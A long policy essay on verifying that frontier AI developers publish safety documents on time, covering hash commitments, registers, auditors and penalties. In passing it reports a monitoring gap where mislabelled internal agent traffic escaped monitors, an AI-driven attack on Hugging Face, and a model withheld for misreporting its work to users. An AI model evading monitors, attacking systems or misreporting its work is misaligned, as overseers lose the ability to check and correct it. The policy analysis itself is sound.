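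The documents published about the six-week postponement were Anthropic's stock market prospectus and an essay by Amodei, which Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, identifies as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, and disclosed there that it had recently delayed pretraining for more than a month. Tech Trenches believes there was a real delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date.

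Starting the clock earlier would bring more of these models under the rule. Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Amodei's proposed legislation would require an assessment before training or internal deployment, according to Mathur. Both proposals would add to reviewers' work. If reports on internal models raised the number of documents from four to 4.5 a month, the average time to completion in the earlier table would double. A rule that covers internal models needs more reviewers or shorter documents.

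### Could AI clear the backlog?

AI developers that are short of reviewers can use their own models to draft a document in minutes and suggest passages to redact. A model could also check whether the company had already published a fact elsewhere, the kind of search that slows down declassification. No developer is known to have published figures on how much time AI saves on its safety documents, so the benefit has to be estimated.

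Suppose a document takes 40 hours of staff time, with 25 hours for drafting and 15 for approval. If AI cuts the drafting to five hours, the total falls to 20 and the same staff can handle twice as many documents. But if lawyers and security staff do the approving and were already the bottleneck, faster drafting only adds to the documents waiting for them. The METR staff member's account suggests that approval takes much of the time, since the companies' answers had to pass through senior staff, lawyers and communications teams.

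The amount of work is also growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is so long that its section on the most dangerous capabilities begins on page 71. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within weeks of GPT-6 Astra. Counting GPT-6.1 Terra and the two GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI launched or documented six models between 3 September and 17 November, more than two a month. Some models shared a card, which reduced the number of documents, but each new model still needed its own tests.

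A team that doubles its output with AI can still fall behind. Suppose it received four documents a month and could clear five. AI raises its capacity to ten, but the number of documents doubles to eight and each becomes 50% longer. The team can now clear fewer than seven a month, so the backlog grows by more than one document a month. If the documents had stayed the same length, the team could clear all eight. Lawmakers could therefore do more to prevent a backlog by asking for concise documents than by relying on AI to process long ones.

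AI redaction also makes mistakes, some of which can't be undone. Suppose a long record contains 500 passages that might be sensitive, and an AI model judges 99% of them correctly. It makes five mistakes, and somebody has to check all 500 passages to find them. The company can restore a passage that the model wrongly removed, but it can't take back a trade secret or a method of attack after publication. A cautious company would probably keep a human check or tell the model to remove anything doubtful, and the latter would produce the excessive redactions described earlier.

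Developers also have to decide how far to trust a model's account of its own safety. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users, so it would have been a poor choice for drafting its own system card. An older or separately tested model could write the draft, but staff would still need to compare it with the original test results. The list of testing times involved the same trade-off. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and the author spot-checked and corrected it, but readers who need to rely on a figure still have to consult the original sources.

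## How could an auditor check that the right document came out on time?

An auditor would have to establish that the developer registered every model the rule covers, gave the right trigger date for each one, published the same text its staff wrote at the time, and had a good reason for each redaction. Anyone with a computer could check the text if the developer had filed a hash, a short code computed from the text, in advance. The other three checks need access to the company's records or staff.

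All of this assumes a public register of models, like the one for clinical trials, that lists a trigger date and a due date for each one. The list Illinois plans to publish won't be enough, because it will cover developers rather than models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

### Checking the text

A hash function turns any file into a short code. SHA-256, a US government standard, produces a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated code. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody is known to have found two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

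Suppose a rule allows three months from first internal use, and a developer starts to use a model on 1 March. The check would work like this:

1. On 1 March, the developer adds a salt (a long random number) to its finished report and computes SHA-256(report + salt).
2. It sends the code to the register, which publishes the code with the date.
3. On 1 June, the developer publishes the report and the salt.
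4. Any reader computes the code again and compares it with the one from 1 March.

Cryptographers call this a hash commitment. If somebody at the company had changed "9 of 30 attacks succeeded" to "3 of 30" in April, the codes wouldn't match.

The salt stops people from guessing the contents early. Safety documents often follow a template, so a rival might know every word of a short statement except whether the risk rating was "high" or "critical". Without a salt, the rival could compute the code for both versions and see which one matched.

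For the check to work, someone other than the developer has to record the code and its date, because a developer that kept the code on its own website could replace it. The register must also accept only one code for each document. Otherwise a developer could register codes for a frank report and a flattering one on 1 March, then wait until June to decide which to release. The developer has to keep the exact file, since opening a report in a word processor and saving it again can change the code even if every word stays the same.

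Honest corrections, like those SpaceXAI made to its Grok 4.6 card, need a procedure too. The developer could file a second code for the corrected version and publish both versions on the due date.

A matching code proves that nobody has changed the document since the developer lodged the code, but not that the document is true or complete. A developer that left a failed test out of its report on 1 March would still pass the check on 1 June. It could also write one version for the register while its managers relied on a franker one, so an auditor should compare the register version with the papers managers used to approve the model.

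An auditor can't use the code to recover a document that the developer refuses to publish or claims to have lost. That would require a third party to hold a full copy, known as a sealed deposit, which it could release automatically on the due date.

### Checking the redactions

A single code for the whole document stops working once the developer removes a sentence, because readers no longer have the original text to put through the hash function. A hash tree solves this by giving each paragraph its own code. For a document of four paragraphs, with H standing for SHA-256:

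A = H(paragraph 1 + salt 1), and likewise B, C and D for the other paragraphs

AB = H(A + B)

CD = H(C + D)

root = H(AB + CD)

The developer lodges the root at the trigger. If it wants to withhold paragraph 3, it publishes the other three paragraphs with their salts, but only the code C for paragraph 3. Readers can compute A, B and D themselves and combine them with C. If the result matches the lodged root, they know that the three visible paragraphs are original and that the developer can't later swap the hidden one for something else.

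Each paragraph needs its own salt. If the whole document shared one salt, readers would learn it from the published paragraphs and could use it to test guesses about a short hidden paragraph.

The tree would help with a weakness of the state laws, which is that redactions have no end date. If the reason for secrecy lapses after a year, the developer publishes paragraph 3 and its salt, and anyone can confirm that the two produce C. An auditor can run the same check in private to confirm that the passage the developer shows it is the one missing from the public version.

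A developer could also use the tree to disclose one paragraph before the due date. In a document with 1,024 paragraphs, the recipient needs only that paragraph, its salt and ten other codes to recompute the root. A hospital that wanted one test result early could check that it came from the lodged report without seeing the rest.

The tree works best when each code covers a small piece of text. If a code covers a long paragraph, a company that wants to hide one number has to withhold the whole paragraph. Codes for single sentences would allow narrower redactions, but readers would see exactly how many sentences were missing and where, which may reveal information.

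Someone has to read a redacted passage and judge the reason for removing it, because no code can show whether a redaction was justified. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a narrow right to redact sensitive information, which wouldn't cover findings that are merely unfavorable. Evaluators would also state whether the missing material affects their conclusions. In practice, OpenAI had a broader right when METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. It could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

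An auditor short of time might check a random sample of redactions. If a document has 200 redactions, ten of them unjustified, an auditor who reads 40 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one bad one. But if only one is unjustified, and it hides an embarrassing test result, the chance of finding it is 20%. Random checks therefore work better for detecting a company's habit of redacting too much than for finding a single important omission. To find that, the auditor should read every redaction in the sections on dangerous capabilities and sample the rest.

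### A system that already works this way

Certificate Transparency is a set of public logs that record the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Google engineers developed it after intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, in 2011 and created false certificates for Google and other sites. *Certificate Transparency*, a 2013 technical standard by Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, describes the design.

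A company that issues certificates sends each new one to a log. The log's operator replies with a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time (the maximum merge delay, traditionally 24 hours). The log is a hash tree, and the operator regularly signs and publishes its root. Outsiders download the entries, confirm that each new tree still contains everything in the old one, and look for certificates that have a timestamp but weren't added to the log by the deadline. Major browsers, including Chrome and Safari, reject new certificates that lack timestamps from approved logs, and a log whose operator breaks the rules can lose its approval.

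In November 2016, Aviator, one of Google's own logs, took about two hours longer than its 24-hour limit to add some certificates. Chrome's developers decided not to accept new timestamps from it but continued to honor earlier ones. The delay did no obvious harm, but the breach was hard to dispute because the limit was exact and outsiders could check whether the log had met it.

Changing even one bit of a file changes its hash, so an honest AI developer could fail the check because its file was damaged. In 2021, a single bit changed in Yeti 2022, a log run by the company DigiCert, probably because of a hardware fault. The entries no longer matched the root that DigiCert had signed, and the company had to close the log to new certificates and set up a replacement. To guard against such damage, a developer should store several copies of the file and test them before the due date.

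A register of AI documents could use the same signed timestamps and public tree, which would stop the register's own staff from backdating an entry. The incentive to log would be harder to copy. Browsers won't accept an unlogged certificate, so issuers have a strong reason to log everything. Customers or cloud companies could similarly refuse to run a model that has no entry in the register. But if only the developer's own staff use a model, nobody outside the developer can refuse it.

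Certificate logs don't check whether a certificate is genuine either, but they work because a website's owner can spot a certificate they never requested. The people most likely to notice a false evaluation result, however, work for the developer.

### Finding unregistered models and false dates

A developer could avoid the whole procedure by not registering a model, or gain time by registering it late. An auditor has four main sources of evidence on this, and each can mislead:

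| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing records | A large training run with no entry in the register | Poor tracking; failed runs and small experiments look similar |
| Internal deployment logs | The day staff or AI agents first used a model | Wrong labels; disputes over what counts as use |
| Staff interviews | Projects under other names; habits that differ from written policy | Poor memory; fear of speaking openly |
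| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Somebody has to know and take the risk |

Computing records can help an auditor find unregistered models, because training a frontier model takes so much computing that it is hard to hide. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, reaching the 10²⁶ operations in the state laws would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 50,000 chips. A company with 100,000 such chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If it attributes 500 million to registered models and 276 million to serving customers, the remaining 100 million would be enough to train a frontier model that isn't in the register, so the auditor should ask what they were used for.

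There may well be an innocent explanation, such as idle chips or hundreds of small experiments. The records may also be poor. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power.

Heavily modified versions of older models are harder to find this way. Illinois counts the computing power used for the original model as well as for later changes, so a developer could create a new frontier model with a few million extra chip-hours, which would not stand out from its ordinary experiments.

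Deployment logs are better evidence of dates. An auditor could compare the date of the first employee request to the model with the date the company gave staff permission to use it. But logs depend on correct labels. During a test at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing one software setting caused the company's system to misclassify traffic from its internal AI agents, making monitors much less likely to examine it. METR was looking for gaps in safety monitoring, but mislabeling could also hide when a model was first used.

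Spot checks would make it riskier for a developer to report a false date. The auditor could pick ten days of the year at random and ask which models answered requests on each. If the developer had used an unregistered model on 60 days, the auditor would have an 84% chance of finding it. If a trigger date was wrong by five days, the chance of detecting the error would be only about 13%. It is probably right that the checks catch serious concealment more reliably than small delays.

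Staff can explain what the records mean, for instance that two code names refer to the same model. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell on-site reviewers things in conversation that they wouldn't put in a formal reply, perhaps including worries they haven't raised with management. The researchers also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the reviewers can't see.

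Whistleblowers matter most if a company has falsified its records, because the auditor's other sources would then be unreliable. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois law protects disclosures about violations of the act as well as about serious dangers. Reporting a missing document should therefore qualify. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem.

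The Illinois protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs would be among the first to notice an unregistered model, but might not count as a "covered employee". A disclosure rule that relies on whistleblowers should protect anyone who works with the models or their records.

### Does the document describe the model in use?

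A document can be published on time and unaltered but still describe a different model from the one people are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model. None of the nine published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the safety document.

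Each developer was scored on up to 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary API access. Totals ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of a possible 37. The main problem was that safety results weren't tied to a particular version of the model, rather than a lack of testing, since seven of the nine developers published numerical results.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't state which dated version produced each result. Anthropic came closest to linking results to a released version, because its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran the evaluations on the final released version. But some of that card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

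The same name can also refer to a series of different models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" on its API for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases, and it announced those changes in its release notes. Abraham and Bucknall use "silent update" for an unannounced change that noticeably affects users. The change could be to the model itself, the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), the classifiers that block harmful requests, or the software that routes each request to a model.

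Silent updates make it harder to check when new documentation is due, as well as what it says. If a rule requires new documentation after a substantial modification, an unannounced change might create a deadline that no one outside the company knows about. Abraham and Bucknall propose more precise tests. A jump in capabilities would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behavior would require updated documents, and any change to a component such as a classifier would have to be logged within a fixed time. They give thresholds only as illustrations, and accept that companies might tune their models to the chosen tests. Keeping some tests secret would reduce this problem.

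Contract terms may restrict outsiders who want to monitor drift. Six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses against competing products that could cover it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for disclosure, explicitly prohibits benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbor for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

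Hashes can tie a document to a model. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who notes the hash can later check that the model is identical. A developer could similarly file hashes of its model weights, system prompt and classifier settings with the document. Customers can't see those files, so an auditor inside the company would have to compute the hashes from the live system and compare them with the filed ones.

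One person did the study's scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence, and the results describe one point in time. The study covers only what outsiders can see, and developers may keep good internal records of which version they tested. If so, an auditor with access to those records could quickly close much of the gap.

Knowing the version still wouldn't let outsiders repeat most tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) covers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of these results, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. A disclosure rule should therefore require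 developers to file the test settings with the scores. Without the settings, an auditor could show that a score hasn't changed but not that it was right.

Reuel and colleagues also found the same model under several names, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". A register would need one permanent identifier for each version, or auditors would waste time checking whether an apparently missing document existed under another name.

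### Who could do the audit?

Five groups might take on some of this work. They differ in what they can see and in how much they depend on the developer.

| Auditor | Start | Access | Independence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditors | 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions | No financial interest; pay can't depend on results | Developer chooses the auditor; yearly review |
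| California's registered auditors | Registry due by 2029 | Depends on the audit | State registration and conflict rules | State's frontier AI law requires no audit |
| EU AI Office | Already operating | Model Reports; power to request documents and evaluate models | Public body | Most documents stay confidential |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No fixed date known | Up to the company | Up to the company | Voluntary |
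| Embedded assessors | Pilots in 2026 | Systems, staff and documents | Depends on the contract | Voluntary; few qualified people |

Illinois gives auditors the strongest legal access in the United States. The Illinois General Assembly's text directs the auditor to check compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. An auditor could therefore check whether each deployed model had its transparency report on launch day. Incident reports and registration are in other sections, so the audit does not have to cover them.

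The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. Publishing a report three days late might not count as material. For a time-lagged rule, it would be better to require a list of every due date and publication date, so that the auditor would not have to judge whether a delay was material.

Developers can require the auditor to work on their premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. This protects secrets but makes it harder to prove later what the auditor saw. Hash codes would help, because an auditor who may not copy a document could still be allowed to write down its 64-character code, which reveals nothing about the contents, and compare it with the published version's code months later.

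California has passed laws on AI auditors but does not yet require the audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on the same day, CIO Dive reports. One of them, SB 813, directs a state agency to set rules for selecting and regulating organizations that assess AI risks, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The other, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. People will be able to report auditor misconduct through the registry.

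An earlier version of AB 1405 defined a covered audit as one that state law requires. If the final version keeps that meaning, the registry may have little effect on frontier developers at first, because SB 53 doesn't require them to have an audit. The independence rules also became weaker. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but according to the summary of the final version, they are only barred from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

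The EU's AI Office is best placed to check dates, because it could compare the Model Reports it already receives with anything the companies published later. The AI Act also lets it evaluate models, either itself or through independent experts. But most of these documents have no public due date for it to enforce, and outsiders can't check its work.

The White House accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company could stop answering its auditor's questions without breaking the law. It therefore adds little unless the companies publish firm terms of access.

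Embedded assessors would see the most, because they work inside a developer's offices with roughly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as the company's own risk assessors. Charnock and colleagues describe two pilots. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 testing part of its monitoring. In July and August, after the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI rather than the planned two.

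The pilots were useful but narrow. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An audit of publication dates would need less technical work but would depend on the same infrastructure data.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors stay in place continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Their main concern is the risk from models that companies use internally, but the arrangement also suits checks on punctual disclosure. An auditor on a short visit learns little about the preceding months. Reviews triggered by a particular event have a further weakness, because often only the developer can see that the event has occurred. An assessor already on site would be much more likely to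 notice a new model on its first day.

Long stays can also make assessors too friendly with the people they assess. To prevent this, Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff, disclosing conflicts of interest and making assessors wait before they join the developer or a rival. Assessors should keep full control of their reports, and their pay should not depend on the findings. Some contracts might include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the results. That would be a serious flaw in a disclosure audit, because the developer could suppress a finding that it had published late.

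These rules are hard to apply in such a small field. Relatively few organizations are qualified to do this work, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Charnock and colleagues cite. People also change employers often. Of the contributors listed in Singer and colleagues' report on California's law, one now works at the state office that receives developers' reports, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. A long ban on such moves would protect independence but could leave too few auditors.

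Splitting the work would ease the shortage. Checking hashes and publication dates requires no AI expertise, so a university library or an accounting firm could do it for every developer. The few people who understand training runs and internal logs could then focus on unregistered models, false dates and disputed redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessors, who could start recording when each new model enters internal use without waiting for the first Illinois audits.

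## What would make developers meet the deadline?

A developer that cares only about money will publish late whenever the delay is worth more to it than the penalty it expects to pay. For the largest AI companies, the maximum penalty in an American state is a few minutes' revenue, so state fines alone probably won't stop them from missing a deadline they dislike. The EU can impose much larger fines. Automatic publication might work better than fines, because the developer would no longer decide when a document comes out.

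### When is it worth being late?

Let V be the value of the delay to the developer, F the size of the penalty, and p the chance that the developer has to pay it. The developer gains from being late unless:

p × F > V

V could be the profit from staying ahead of a rival for another three months, or just the salaries the company saves by not hiring reviewers. The chance p is often smaller than it looks, because somebody has to notice the breach, the authorities have to bring a case, and they have to win it. If those steps have chances of 50%, 20% and 80%, p is 8%.

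California, New York and Illinois each set a maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to publish a required document. California's is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins gives the same figures for Illinois.

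Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the European Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026.

The table compares these limits with revenue of $65 billion a year, or about $124,000 a minute, which is roughly the rate reported for the largest AI developers in the second half of 2026.

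| Law | Maximum penalty | Who brings the case | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | 8 minutes |
| New York, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney general | 8 minutes, then 24 minutes |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney general | 8 minutes, then 24 minutes |
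| EU | 3% of annual revenue (about $2 billion) | European Commission | 11 days |

A developer can no longer expect to gain from missing the deadline once the chance of a penalty reaches V divided by F. The next table shows this threshold for delays of different value, assuming the maximum penalty.

| Value of the delay | California | Later violation in New York or Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
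| $100,000 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.005% |
| $1 million | 100% | 33% | 0.05% |
| $10 million | Never deters | Never deters | 0.5% |
| $100 million | Never deters | Never deters | 5% |

California couldn't deter a delay worth $10 million to a developer even if it punished every breach. The EU's maximum fine could deter the same delay with a 1-in-200 chance of being imposed. But the Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, and a $2 billion fine for one late document seems unlikely.

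Lawmakers in California and New York started with higher limits. California cut its limit from $10 million to $1 million, according to the state Assembly's analysis of SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its limits from $10 million and $30 million. The original figures would have made little difference to the biggest companies, since $30 million is about four hours' revenue in the example. They would have mattered more to a company just above the laws' $500 million revenue threshold, because such a company needs about 17 hours to earn even $1 million.

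The calculation leaves out some consequences of being late, such as bad publicity, worried customers and lawyers' bills. It also treats every document as valuable to rivals, when many are not. If delaying publication of routine test results is worth only $50,000 to a developer, a modest chance of a $1 million fine could be enough to make it publish on time. The state penalties are weakest for records of training methods, where the developer has the most to gain from waiting.

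### How a daily fine changes the calculation

The three state laws tie the penalty for a missing document to the severity of the violation, up to a maximum. A court could treat a longer delay as more severe, but the penalty could not exceed that maximum. A company that has missed the deadline and expects the maximum penalty therefore has no financial reason to publish next week rather than next year, unless the state can count the continuing delay as further violations.

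A daily fine gives it a reason. Each day, the company compares the value of one more day's secrecy with the extra fine it expects. Suppose secrecy is worth v₀ a day on the due date and loses value over time, falling to about 37% of v₀ after τ days. With a daily fine of d, the company publishes after this many days:

t = τ·ln(v₀/(p·d))

The table uses invented values of v₀ = $100,000, τ = 120 days and p = 50%.

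| Daily fine | Days late |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 636 |
| $10,000 | 359 |
| $100,000 | 83 |
| $200,000 | 0 |

New York and Illinois can already fine a large developer $1,000 a day, but only over the statement that gives its ownership, addresses and contacts. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) lets the state office levy the fine after notice and a hearing, without the attorney general having to sue. That probably makes a penalty more likely, but a full year of fines comes to only $365,000.

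Both states also forbid a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current statement. This ban is a much bigger threat than the fine, but officials might hesitate to enforce something so drastic over a missing form. Neither state applies the ban to late documents about models.

A daily fine could instead rise with revenue. At 1% of average daily revenue, a company earning $65 billion a year would owe about $1.8 million a day, while one earning $500 million would owe about $14,000. The fines would take three years to add up to the EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue. Large companies could stop the fine on any day by publishing, though they might still call it excessive for paperwork.

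### Enforcement up to December 2026

No fine, lawsuit or confirmed investigation under SB 53 is publicly known. The law has applied for less than a year, and an undisclosed investigation could be under way.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law in February 2026, days after the company released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's own safety framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

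OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

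The policy advocate Nathan Calvin thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It isn't clear whether the Midas Project filed a formal complaint. No outcome is known for this accusation or for the group's later one about missing risk ratings in OpenAI's system cards.

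Neither accusation was about a late document. A missed deadline would be easier to prove, because the attorney general would need only the trigger date and the publication date. The GPT-5.3-Codex case, by contrast, depends on what a sentence in OpenAI's policy meant. A clear deadline could therefore raise p even if the fine stayed the same.

That advantage disappears if outsiders can't see the trigger. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Those sources can catch a missing system card after a public launch, but they could easily miss a late report on a model that only employees use.

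California's duty to report incidents has also proved narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This may be partly because, before passing the bill, lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. However large the fine is, the state can't impose it for not filing a report that the law didn't require.

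States can also use older laws. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law (rules from past court decisions). A state with no AI disclosure law could sue on similar grounds if a company misleads the public about safety. Such a suit is less useful against a company that only publishes late, since the state would have to show that the silence was deceptive or unfair.

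By December 2026, New York and Illinois had nothing to enforce yet. The European Commission had been able to impose fines for only about four months, too short a time to judge how often it will do so.

### Does weak enforcement defeat a disclosure law?

Shen and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI transparency laws commonly fail in three ways, which they call fallacies. They studied laws that make developers describe their training data, especially California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act, but much of their argument also applies to safety documents.

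The first failure is a "specification gap" between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. For example, a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their personal data would need some way to search the training set, but the laws require only general descriptions. Similarly, outsiders can't check a safety test's result from a summary.

The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what the rules require of companies and what the authorities make them do. Shen and colleagues use American food labels as their main example because campaigners often propose "nutrition labels" for AI. In 1994, the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Agriculture Department, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random checks. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court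 injunctions for misleading labels.

Private lawsuits haven't filled the gap. Consumers can't sue under federal law over a misleading food label, although competitors can. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as containing pomegranate juice. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed in 2014, but a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016.

AB 2013 is weaker still because it names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format for the disclosures. Shen and colleagues expect the state to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that lists copyrighted books in its training data may invite a far more expensive copyright claim, so it may be rational for the developer to break the disclosure law.

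A developer with an embarrassing safety report could reason the same way. If the report would help injured customers sue, V includes the damages the company hopes to avoid, and a $1 million penalty looks even smaller.

Shen and colleagues call the third failure the "impact gap", in which a law produces accurate disclosures without changing what companies do. Readers may not understand the documents or may have no better product to switch to. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much carried less risk of a penalty than declaring too little.

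The paper recommends that a disclosure law name one main agency, give it enough resources, and set penalties in proportion to the violation. Each state frontier law meets the first condition by making the attorney general responsible for penalizing missing documents. Whether the attorneys general will have enough AI experts is uncertain. The penalties are poorly proportioned, because a company with $65 billion in revenue faces the same maximum penalty as one with $600 million.

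Weak enforcement can undermine a disclosure law without making it useless. Clinical trial sponsors submitted most of the results they owed, though some were late, even when the FDA was collecting no fines. A law can influence companies that want to be seen as law-abiding or already have staff to do the work. Weak enforcement matters most for companies that see a real advantage in waiting.

Shen and colleagues also warn that policing disclosure can take staff away from cases of more harmful conduct. An attorney general with a handful of AI specialists might do more good by investigating a dangerous model than by pursuing a system card that came out ten days late. This is a reason to favor penalties that an agency can apply automatically, based on the dates in a register.

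Supporters of the state laws see light penalties as acceptable at this stage. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy, so that lawmakers needn't choose between acting too early and acting too late. But if companies withhold the documents that make them look worst, lawmakers will base the next law on a misleading sample.

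### Publishing a sealed copy automatically

If a developer deposits the full document under seal with a third party, the third party can publish it at the deadline without the developer's help. The developer gains nothing by stalling, much as an inventor can't delay publication of a patent application that the patent office already has.

The developer could still refuse to deposit the document or deposit it late, so fines for those failures would still be necessary. An auditor could discover a missing deposit within days of the trigger, which would give the authorities the rest of the permitted lag to obtain the document before it is due to be published.

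The obvious objection is theft, since a single store of every developer's unpublished research would attract foreign intelligence services as well as rivals. Keeping model weights and passwords out of the deposit and deleting each file soon after publication would limit the damage.

The developer could also encrypt the document and use a standard method called Shamir's secret sharing to divide the key among five custodians, so that any three could rebuild it but two would learn nothing about it. In simplified form, the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian receives one other point on the parabola. Any three of these points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but two are consistent with every possible key.

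If each custodian had a 2% chance a year of having its share stolen, and the thefts were independent, the chance of three shares being stolen in the same year would be about 1 in 13,000. If one custodian held the whole key, the chance of it being stolen would be 1 in 50. Real thefts may not be independent, since one software flaw could expose several custodians, so custodians should use different systems. A thief would also need the encrypted file, and might find it simpler to steal the original from the developer.

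Nobody can tell whether an encrypted file contains a risk report or gibberish until it is decrypted, so someone would have to read the document before the developer encrypts it. An auditor could do this in the developer's offices without taking a copy away.

Automatic release could also publish something dangerous, such as a reliable way to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and nobody could undo that. To avoid this, the developer could deposit two versions, a complete one that stays sealed and a redacted one for publication. The auditor would then have the whole delay before publication to examine the redactions.

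If the auditor and the developer still disagreed about a passage when it was due for publication, the rule could depend on why the developer wanted to withhold it. A passage that might help an attacker would stay sealed until someone decided the dispute, because publishing it by mistake would harm the public. A passage withheld only as a trade secret would be published, since a mistake would mostly harm the company, which would have had months to prove its case. Companies would then try to describe trade secrets as security risks, so the auditor should have to confirm the danger before a passage can stay sealed for security reasons.

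In the United States, developers might argue that forced publication takes their property without compensation. The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint about pesticide data in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). It held that trade secrets can be property, but that a company has no claim if it submitted the data to the government knowing that the law allowed disclosure. An automatic-release rule would therefore be legally safer if it covered only documents submitted after it took effect, although a company with no real choice about submitting them could argue that its case was different.

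### Contracts, signatures and public lists

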